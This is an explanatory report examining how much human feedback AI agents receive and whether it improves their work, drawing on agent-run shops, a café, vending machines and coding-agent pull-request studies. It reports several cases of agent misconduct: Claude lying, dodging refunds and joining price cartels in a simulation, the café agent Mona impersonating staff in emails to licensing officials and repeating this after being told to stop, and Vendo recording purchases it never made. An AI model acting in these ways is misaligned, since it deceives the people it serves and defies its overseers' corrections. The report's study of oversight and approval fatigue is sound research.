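Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

OpenAI had an AI system, rather than the researchers, judge whether each task had succeeded. In the September report, this "agentic classifier" counted only tasks whose actual outcomes it could determine. The task lengths were also estimates. The November comparison used an updated method. The figures are least informative about tasks whose results are hardest to check, because those tasks are more likely to have uncertain outcomes and be left out.

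Better agents may not explain all of the doubling. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, and the large differences in success rates between kinds of work make this a serious possibility. Suppose a team's tasks consist only of monitoring and serving code, with the success rates above. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the average success rate rises from 30% to 47%, although the agents haven't improved. The team does gain by learning what to delegate, but that gain comes from human judgement about the agent.

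Success on a task also doesn't mean that the researchers were happy with the work. The Rundown AI reports that people OpenAI interviewed for the November account still complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. One explanation is that code can run and give the right result but be as untidy as the patches that METR's maintainers rejected. Even so, the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole rise. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR reached the view stated in the title and added that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

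### Faults that a short comment would fix

Nearly all these studies give an agent one attempt and no feedback. That is the right way to test work that nobody will review, but a poor way to measure how far agents fall short of people, who rarely work without feedback. For example, if a maintainer tells a developer that a patch lacks documentation, the developer can add it and get the patch merged. Most of the human patches in METR's second study had gone through this kind of review before the projects accepted them, but the agents' patches hadn't. For this reason, METR says its results don't show a basic limit on what agents can do.

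Suppose 100 patches pass their tests and a maintainer accepts 50 of them. Of the other 50, 30 only break the project's conventions, and the agent corrects 24 of these after a one-line comment. The remaining 20 have deeper faults, and the agent fixes 4 of them after a comment. The maintainer now accepts 78. A study of single attempts would report a loss of 50 patches, but 28 of those needed only a short comment and a second look from the maintainer. Counting those 28 as total failures makes the agent seem much less useful than it is.

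This argument doesn't count against Buterin, because fixing those same 28 patches would be the benefit of human feedback. If brief comments can fix a lot of work, leaving people out sacrifices quality that would take little effort to keep. METR didn't test this, so it is unknown how many patches comments would fix. In Upwork's study, one round of expert comments and a second try fixed only about a fifth of the failed jobs, though patches that already pass their tests are probably easier to fix.

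Fixing many of these faults may not require feedback on each job. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the problems with code quality and project standards. If a maintainer writes a page of project rules once and every later patch follows it, the agent can work with much less supervision and little loss of quality. Such rules wouldn't help with faults that depend on the particular job, such as a misread problem statement or an invented figure.

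OpenAI's September report found that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. A count of unaided successes leaves these tasks out. For example, if 60 of 100 such tasks succeeded and people intervened in 32 of those, the unaided success rate would be only 28%. The other 32 would not necessarily have failed without help, because researchers may also interrupt an agent when they change their minds about what they want, or to save it from a detour that it would eventually have abandoned by itself.

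## Observed cases: agents that run businesses

Conway Research defines the Automaton partly by a rule that could answer calls for supervision: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." For this rule to replace human review, useless agents have to run out of money fairly soon. The shrinking balance also has to push agents towards useful work before the money runs out. Otherwise, the market removes bad agents only after they have produced slop. Several people have now given agents real money and published the results.

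### An Automaton with no customers

One user ran an Automaton for 14 days and posted the results as issue 300 in the project's public code repository. The blogger vmxd, who had read the project's code, relays the numbers in *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*. The agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on language model fees and earned nothing.

The goals included "Compile prospect list", "Draft outreach sequence" and "Create live proposal batch #265". According to vmxd, nobody had asked for the proposals, and the prospects were imaginary. If the agent numbered its batches from one, most of the 276 goals must have been near-copies of each other. The software still recorded every goal as completed, so the completion count did not measure usefulness.

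vmxd thought the engineering was good and blamed the premise, because "survival pressure does not create customers". The balance certainly gave the agent little to go on. It fell by about $2.80 a day on average, and a better proposal would not have slowed it down if nobody was there to read it.

An agent can learn from a lack of sales only if real people see its offer. Suppose one proposal in 100 normally leads to a sale. The chance that 276 proposals lead to none is about 6%, so an agent that had really sent that many could conclude that something was wrong with its offer. If nobody received them, zero sales were certain, so the agent learned nothing about its work.

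The agent wasn't running out of money quickly either. At 14 cents a goal, $1,000 would have kept it going for almost a year and paid for about 7,000 goals. If models became ten times cheaper, the same $1,000 would pay for about 70,000. The market would eventually stop such an agent, but lower costs would let it produce more work first.

This was one run by one user, and nobody ran a supervised copy for comparison. A person who looked at the list of goals on the second day would probably have noticed that the agent was writing to no one, but might not have found a customer for it. Wen expects most agents to fail anyway, so a single failure doesn't count against his view.

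### Competent work that hardly anyone pays for

In August 2026 a developer in Poland gave an agent a server, a wallet with 21.5 USDC (a digital token worth one US dollar) and the job of paying for itself. The developer describes the result in a funding application on Manifund, a website where people raise money for projects. After a month the wallet held 22.61 USDC, so the agent had earned 1.11. The developer estimates that the server cost about $10 a day. That makes about $300 for the month, or 270 times what the agent earned. (The application says 125 times, which would fit two weeks of server costs.)

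The wallet grew, so the developer must have been paying for the server. If the agent had paid its own bill, it would have stopped after two days.

Yet its work seems to have been decent. It submitted 50 entries for bounties, which are rewards for completing a posted task. No one rejected any of them, and two won first place, one against 128 people. The entries that weren't rejected weren't necessarily accepted, since a contest organiser may never reply to the losers, but the two wins are reasonable evidence of quality.

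The agent still earned almost nothing, partly because a contest usually needs only one winning entry. The second-best logo may be competent but of no use to the person who wanted a logo. An agent can therefore meet a professional standard repeatedly while hardly anyone benefits from its work. However, a low price doesn't prove that a winning entry was of little value to whoever received it.

All the money came from bounties, which are tasks posted by people who want the result. Nobody had asked for the work the Automaton proposed. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, on another agent's blog, samiopenlife, describes a similar case in which the agent's only income came from one client job in its second week. An agent's account of its own finances deserves less trust, however.

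| Agent | Period | Cost | Earned | Share of cost covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | 14 days | $39.26 | $0 | 0% |
| Manifund wallet | About a month | About $300 (server) | $1.11 | 0.4% |
| samiopenlife | 79 days | About $2,370 | $50 | 2% |

The developer in Poland then looked for buyers. On 21 August they counted 15,155 listings in the registry of x402, a payment system that lets agents buy data and software from each other. Together the listings had taken in about $32,000 in 30 days, 68% of it from a single listing for gift cards. The median listing made two cents a month. On another marketplace, OpenTask, 290 agents offered their services, and nobody had ever hired any of them.

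Wen predicted this kind of skewed distribution. Average sales give a rough check of whether the profitable sellers earn enough to offset the others' losses. Sales, including gift cards, came to $2.11 per listing per month. If the average listing costs more than that to run, the sellers lose money as a group. Many listings probably cost less, because one server can support hundreds of them. But without the gift cards, sales came to only about $10,000, enough to pay for 34 servers like the one in the experiment.

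By 31 August the number of listings had fallen to 14,441, and hundreds were appearing and vanishing every day. So sellers leave, as the market argument predicts, but the census doesn't measure whether those that remain are more useful. Sales between agents are also weaker evidence of usefulness than sales to people. If one agent buys a list of prospects from another and uses it to write proposals that nobody reads, the seller gets paid even though no person has benefited.

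The developer was asking for $8,000 to repeat the census every month, so they had a reason to make the first one sound interesting. They also admit that one agent run by one person can't show whether agents in general are unable to earn a living or this one wasn't good enough. The registry also leaves out agents that sell to people in ordinary ways, and someone whose agent makes good money has good reason to keep quiet about how.

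### Vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has given its agents customers from the first day, which the other agents lacked. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic to put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop (a fridge and some baskets) in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first month or so. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a messaging service. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. Claudius had instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

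Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru (a Scottish soft drink) that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It also bought a large number of tungsten cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest drop in the value of the business.

Claudius had trouble running the shop even though it received plenty of feedback. One employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff because they made up "99%" of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Another customer told it that nobody would pay $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, but Claudius changed nothing. Meanwhile, other customers talked it into discounts and free goods. Customers give feedback that serves their own interests,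 and someone who wants a cheap tungsten cube has no reason to protect the shop's margins.

Claudius lost money because it charged its customers too little, so the losses don't show that it was making slop. Its customers gained from its work. It quickly found two suppliers when someone asked for a Dutch chocolate milk, and people wanted the metal cubes enough to start a craze. An agent's balance also falls when it sells something useful below cost, so a falling balance isn't always a sign of useless work, contrary to the market argument.

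By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of several companies, with total sales of just over $14,000. The company says in its *Safety Report* (2025) that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" by its staff. The staff monitored almost every conversation with customers, handled refunds and reviewed emails before they went out. They stopped an email to MIT that asked to license new algorithms on behalf of a customer who had pretended to have a million dollars.

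The report's worst case began with a "Happy Hour", when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold store credit at $1 per $50. One customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. The balance did not clearly show the problem, because the agent counted the $1,000 as a cash injection and would have to honour the credit only later. When someone asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

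Here a single question seems to have put the agent back on track when its balance had not. Andon Labs says more generally that reminding an agent of its profit goal can keep it on track. This supports Buterin's view, but nobody measured how often reminders worked or how the agents did without them. Customers could rescue the agents, but they also caused much of the trouble by trying to fool each machine several times a day.

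Older models could misread even a correct balance. Andon Labs founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund describe an example on a podcast, Latent Space's *Reality*. In their vending business simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, noticed it was still paying $2 a day for its site, and reported the charge to the FBI as cybercrime. Newer models complete the simulated year every time.

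The agents don't always make money honestly. In a version where several agents compete, Latent Space reports that Claude lied, avoided paying refunds and took part in price cartels, all of which can raise a balance at the customers' expense. Money is a proxy, like the reward models in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, and an agent that gets better at making it may also get better at doing so in ways nobody wants. Backlund and Petersson like money as a test score because, unlike a percentage, it has no ceiling, but this also means that an agent can always gain more by cheating.

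### How the vending business recovered

The real shop did much better in its second phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. Anthropic had replaced the original model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It had also given Claudius a customer database, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and a stock list that showed what each item had cost.

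Anthropic also added an AI boss called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the boss approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects the business made money in spite of Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before it answered a request. People wrote these procedures after studying what had gone wrong in the first phase. This was also human feedback, but it came months later and changed the agent's design, so it applied to every later sale. This suggests that a long feedback distance does less harm if someone eventually reviews what happened and can change how the agent works.

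Anthropic improved the model, tools and instructions over the same period, so it isn't possible to tell from the recovery how much each change contributed. The customers, who were staff, had also grown tired of asking for discounts.

People also remained involved. Claudius was given no way to pay for stock, so that it would always check with a human before buying. When it was about to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee had to tell it that it couldn't hire a security guard, let alone at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Outside Anthropic, reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* talked the agent into giving away products and buying a PlayStation and a live fish, according to the trade publication Retail Customer Experience.

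In June 2026 Petersson told a conference of executives that the first machine was doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring". Now, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the remark but gives no figures to support it. Six months after the launch would have been autumn 2025, but in December 2025 Anthropic still wrote that the business "cannot yet reliably make a profit" on even the most popular items, and that the agents needed a great deal of human support.

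Petersson may still have been right by June, since models had improved again and there is a limit to how well anyone can run a fridge business. But he also said that agents do better with simpler businesses, and a demonstration for the same conference supported this. About 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for the event. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before the event. The supplies arrived just in time, so someone checking only the final result would have found little wrong, but anyone relying on Vendo's notes a day earlier would have been badly misled.

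### The shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs was also using an AI agent called Luna to run a shop in San Francisco. It gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on the shop and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna chose the goods, set the prices and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

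Early reports disagree about how the business was doing. In *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, an April report for a local television station, Pena (2026) said the shop was making a profit. According to KTVU, Luna forecast a profit within three months and the founders thought that unlikely. Both reports could be right if they count different costs, since a shop can make a profit on the goods it sells and still lose money after rent and wages. The rent was $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). If half of each sale is left after paying for the goods, Luna had to sell $15,000 worth a month to cover the rent alone.

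A *New York Times* reporter who visited that month saw little evidence that the business was doing well. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), which reprints the reporter's article, describes a shop with no sign outside and no price tags inside. The stock included four copies of a book about mushrooms, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four and many candles.

Any experienced shopkeeper would have noticed the missing price tags on entering the store. Luna had no way to do that, but the two people who worked there could have told it. They may not have seen that as their job. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the store lead, Felix Johnson, said "We're not pushing sales" and explained that they were seeing what went right and what went wrong. A shop may earn less if its staff are observing an experiment instead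 of trying to sell things, whether a person or an AI manages it.

However, publicity brought in customers an ordinary gift shop would not have had. Axios met people who had gone out of their way to visit after hearing about the experiment. A blog post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, concedes that "novelty brings people in once" and that quality has to bring them back. Sales from those first visits reflect people's interest in AI more than Luna's choice of candles, so repeat business would be a better measure of usefulness.

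### The café in Stockholm

The café, which also opened in April 2026, has a longer record. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started with a budget of $21,000. It arranged the electricity, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, found suppliers and hired baristas, who make and serve the coffee. By May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Landymore's headline also described Gemini as "inexorably driving it out of business". That month, the trade site PYMNTS covered the same café under the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

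Mona became known for its strange orders. It bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a handful of staff. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, according to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

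A manager who spent a minute checking each order would have stopped most of this, but that probably wouldn't have saved the café. Spending exceeded sales by more than $10,000, and napkins and gloves are cheap. If all the useless supplies cost $1,000, they would account for less than a tenth of the shortfall. Andon Labs hoped that one-off set-up costs explained much of the rest.

Set-up costs can't explain the autumn figures. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that most days in November brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many days the fees for running Mona equalled or exceeded the takings. In its first weeks, the café took roughly $200 a day. If a typical purchase costs $10, fewer than ten bring in less than $100, so daily takings seem to have fallen by at least half once the novelty wore off.

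Reviewing Mona's orders would not fix that. Suppose a barista costs $200 a day and each purchase leaves $6 after ingredients. The café then needs 34 purchases a day to pay one barista. A good human manager might have found more customers with a better menu or different opening hours, or might have failed too, because the city's coffee trade is competitive (Daily Sabah, *Meet Mona*, 2026).

Poor memory probably did more damage to daily operations. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told reporters that Mona forgets what it has ordered when the record no longer fits into the text the model can process at one time. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. An agent with this problem can also forget people's feedback. According to PYMNTS, Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee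 because it reasoned that officials would answer a human sooner. After someone told it to stop, it did the same thing under another colleague's name, though forgetting may not be the reason.

Under the Automaton's rule, Mona would have been shut down long before November. Less than $5,000 of its original budget remained in May, and it has hardly covered its costs since. Andon Labs told PYMNTS that the café is a place to discover how agents fail rather than a commercial venture, which is presumably why the company has kept paying. That is a good reason, but it means the market did not decide whether Mona kept running. The same is true of any agent that someone runs for a reason other than sales, such as curiosity or propaganda.

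### What a comparison would need

The vending machines did better than the café, but they also stood in offices full of people who liked AI, had no barista to pay, and ran on different models. Any of these differences could explain the better results, so the comparison doesn't show that agents can run a vending machine but not a café. None of the differences has much to do with how often a person checked the agent's decisions.

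Nobody ran a comparable shop or café with a human manager either. New cafés with human managers often lose money too, so Mona's losses alone can't show that it managed worse than a person would have. Testing Buterin's claim would require comparing the same agent with and without review, which Andon Labs could do fairly cheaply with its vending machines. It could randomly pick half of them, have someone review every order and price there for three months, and leave the others alone except in emergencies. With only seven machines, as in 2025, the test would detect a large effect but probably miss a modest one.

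The people who run these experiments also benefit from attention. Andon Labs sells tests of AI systems, and a café full of rubber gloves and a vending machine that no human could beat are both good advertisements for those tests. Anthropic sells the model that ran the fridge. Neither company hid its failures, and the café's accounts are unflattering. But reporters and readers hear about agents that do something funny or astonishing, and an agent that earns $40 a month selling spreadsheet templates would probably not make the news.

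## Observed cases: coding agents in real software projects

Only a few agents have run shops, but by August 2025 agents had submitted more than 900,000 changes to public software projects, and people had to decide whether to accept them. Companies that sell coding agents can also see how often users step in. Nobody varied the amount of feedback at random, so these records are better evidence of how much feedback agents get and what happens to their work than of whether the feedback affected the outcome.

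### How much feedback coding agents get

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the cut-off for the longest 0.1% of runs rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and ambition were part of the cause.

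Feedback distance also depends on the number of steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which each message from the user set off about ten actions on average. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. (An AI model made these estimates from the transcripts.)

Among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, people seem to supervise complex tasks less closely than simple ones. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, probably because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Both figures are upper limits, since the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

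When Anthropic collected these data, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user turned this off. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

These two trends are compatible. Users who approve every step can stop a mistake by refusing the next step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while users who have turned approvals off can only interrupt. Part of the increase in interruptions may therefore be corrections that users once made by refusing a step. Experienced users may also be better at noticing problems, or may attempt harder tasks. People who disliked the tool probably gave up long before their 750th session, so the comparison is partly between different people.

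Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The models improved during those months, and people have less to correct when an agent makes fewer mistakes, so these figures don't show that the interventions were unnecessary.

The user's expertise seems to matter more than how often they send messages. The agent took about 12 actions per message from experts and about 5 per message from novices. But only 15% of novices' sessions succeeded with hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or better. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar value. However, the expertise ratings, which a model produced, depended partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so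 a session that went badly could have made its user look like a novice.

### Approvals that carry little information

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so approving could be right almost every time. To test whether people would notice a harmful command, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Once per session, the study replaced the command in a permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had earlier called this problem "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

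Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous. If users refuse 13.6% of the dangerous commands and 3% of all commands, the share that is dangerous falls only from 1% of all commands to 0.89% of those approved. A person's approval of all 400 of an agent's actions is therefore poor evidence that the actions were safe, and even weaker evidence that the work was good.

The testers had nothing to lose in an artificial environment, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own code. Anthropic was also announcing a replacement for these requests, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Since August 2026, this check has been the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans, so most of Claude Code's actions there are now autonomous. The check is meant to block dangerous actions, so it wouldn't stop Claude Code from writing a program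 that is safe but pointless.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents before starting work. People can judge a plan by what they want, whereas a permission request may show them a line of code while they are in the middle of another task. A yes-or-no answer that is "yes" 97% of the time carries at most 0.19 bits of information, while one that is "yes" 61% of the time can carry 0.96 bits, about five times as much. Someone who reviews the plan and skips the permission requests may therefore lose very little feedback on quality, even though they give far fewer approvals.

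### How often projects accept agents' changes

Public projects record which pull requests they merge. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests by five coding agents. They identified agents' work by traces such as bot account names. *AIDev* (2026) describes a larger version with 932,791 pull requests, up to 1 August 2025.

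In the first version, Li and colleagues compared 7,122 agent pull requests with 6,628 human ones in popular projects. The last column of this table leaves out pull requests that were still open:

| Author | Merged | Rejected | Merged, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 83% |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 62% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 71% |
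| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 50% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 54% |

Every agent did worse than people on both measures, but the size of the gap depends on how one counts undecided pull requests. Almost 30% of Copilot's were still awaiting a decision. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) used a later version of the data and counted only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. Copilot's acceptance rate in that sample was 68%.

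Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, extended the record to November 2025 for 489 popular Python projects. The projects had merged 77% of the 9,428 agent pull requests they had closed. That rate seems close to the human one, largely because Codex wrote almost two thirds of the pull requests and had 90% merged. The other four agents together had about 55% merged, and Devin only 38%. Merged changes by agents were about as likely to introduce bugs as merged changes by people, or slightly less likely, but this comparison covers only changes that projects had chosen to accept.

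Acceptance rates also don't show the work people did before accepting. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, found that projects merged 83.8% of 567 Claude Code pull requests, and that 54.9% of the merged requests went in without further changes. Projects therefore accepted about 46% of the agent's submissions as they were and another 38% after revision. If projects had been required to accept or reject the first version, they would probably have rejected some of that 38%. However, some of the revisions may have been trivial, and the agent may have made some of them without being asked.

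All these rates describe old agents. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) used an expanded version of AIDev, downloaded in August 2026, but even that version ends in October 2025.

### What acceptance and rejection mean

A project may reject good work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which most rejected pull requests were abandoned by reviewers, duplicated other work, or failed builds or tests. Of these reasons, only failed builds or tests clearly point to poor code. A duplicate may be correct but useless because someone else has already fixed the problem, and reviewers may abandon a pull request only because nobody had time to read it.

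Developers may also accept work that nobody has examined. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no record of human review. If a developer merges an agent's change into their own project without reading it, acceptance reflects the developer's confidence more than the quality of the code. The maintainers in METR's study did read the code, and they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

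The mix of tasks also affects acceptance rates. For documentation, Codex (88.6%) and Claude Code (85.7%) had higher acceptance rates than people (76.5%). By contrast, *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects rejected 46% of 3,225 bug fixes by the four agents other than Codex. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) likewise found that agents did better on maintenance work, such as documentation and build settings, than on changes to what a program does.

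Agents also get their work in different ways. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that a project's maintainers assign a reported problem to Copilot, which then writes the code and opens the pull request by itself. Its failures are therefore public. If another agent's user checks the code first and throws away bad attempts, those failures never enter the data, which makes that agent look better.

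Comparing the same people's work with and without an agent removes some of these differences. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a comparison in which projects merged developers' Claude Code pull requests less often than the ones the same developers wrote themselves. But the developers may still have given the agent different tasks from the ones they did themselves.

The datasets also miss a lot of agent work. *Agentic Very Much!* (2026) found that agents had written almost all the code in many new projects, and that much of their activity left no detectable trace. Some pull requests labeled human in these comparisons were therefore probably written by AI. If slop is mostly in new projects with no users, a dataset of popular projects will contain very little of it.

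### Whether reviewers are paying less attention

Projects have started to review agents' work more often. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% in 2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the rate for pull requests written by people. Projects that skipped some reviews did so more often for tests (69%) than for bug fixes (25%), which suggests that they skipped review where a mistake would matter less.

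Reviewers can scrutinize agents' code less as they review more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review among people's earliest reviews to 0.79 among their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general.

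Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers approved out of habit as their workload grew. They acknowledge that the agents' code may also have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to slip changes with known faults into the review queue, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where human attention per change fell. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company had nearly met that goal and labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, automatic review covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved them without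 comment. But the rate at which developers undid changes or had to fix them after merging stayed flat.

This is the best evidence in the software record that people can review less without an obvious loss of quality. But the company added automatic review and got better models over the same period, so this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of reducing human review. At a flat rate, doubling the number of changes also doubles the number of faulty ones, to about the same degree. Developers also undo only the mistakes they notice, and code that works but is hard to understand may cause no trouble until someone needs to change it.

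*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now do everything human review is meant to do, and that compulsory human review only looks reassuring. The company's experience fits the second claim better than the first, since its human reviewers checked less and less but never stopped entirely.

### Speed, warnings and complexity

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed whole projects for months to measure damage that appears more slowly. It covered 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It dated each adoption by when a Cursor settings file first appeared.

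A "difference-in-differences" design compares how these projects changed after adopting Cursor with how similar projects without it changed over the same period. A before-and-after comparison alone would attribute to Cursor everything else that changed in the meantime, and a comparison with other projects alone would be misleading if busier projects were more likely to adopt it. Suppose a project has 100 warnings before adopting Cursor and 150 six months later, while similar projects without Cursor go from 100 to 115. The project would presumably have reached 115 anyway, so the estimated effect of Cursor is the increase from 115 to 150, or about 30%.

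As a comparison group, He and colleagues chose 1,380 projects that used the same programming languages and had shown similar activity over the previous six months. The method works only if both groups would have followed parallel trends had nobody adopted Cursor. No one can observe that, but the groups did follow roughly parallel trends before the adoption.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to agents that work more autonomously, such as Codex and Devin, which submit finished pull requests. In both studies, a program checked the code and issued warnings about possible bugs, security holes and parts that are hard to maintain. It also scored the code's complexity, or how hard it is to follow.

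| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Autonomous agents, as a project's first AI tool | Autonomous agents, in projects already using an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved changes per month | No clear change | +36% | No clear change |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +77% | No clear change |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (uncertain) |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as much code in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings and complexity stayed high. The accumulated complexity slowed later work, but probably not by enough to cancel the gain. He and colleagues therefore suspect that many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

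The projects had more warnings to clean up, but this doesn't mean that each line of code was worse. When He and colleagues accounted for the size of the code, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings. But complexity was still about 9% higher than the size of the code and the pace of work would explain.

Neither study varied human feedback. Still, a developer using Cursor works alongside the agent in the editor, whereas an autonomous agent hands over a finished change. If a longer feedback distance were the main cause of poor code, the last two columns of the table should show much worse results than the first. Complexity rose by about the same amount in all three, and warnings rose less with the autonomous agents. This is only weak evidence against Buterin's view, because the projects and models differed. In the projects that already used an AI editor, complexity was also rising before they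 adopted the agents, so the agents can't be the only cause of the increase.

### How AI reports ended curl's bug bounty

The maintainers of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data over the internet, have dealt with both very bad and very good AI output. In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the bounty would stop on 31 January 2026.

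By then, AI chatbots had made it easy to produce a convincing report without understanding the code. Some reports described functions that didn't exist, or presented ordinary use of a common function as a flaw. Stenberg estimated that 30% to 70% of reports were slop, and said this hadn't happened two years earlier. By the end, fewer than one report in twenty was real, according to the summary of Stenberg's talk *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*.

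Stenberg tried several remedies first. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that a new form asked people whether they had used AI. Three or four said yes, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning people didn't work because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty money for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

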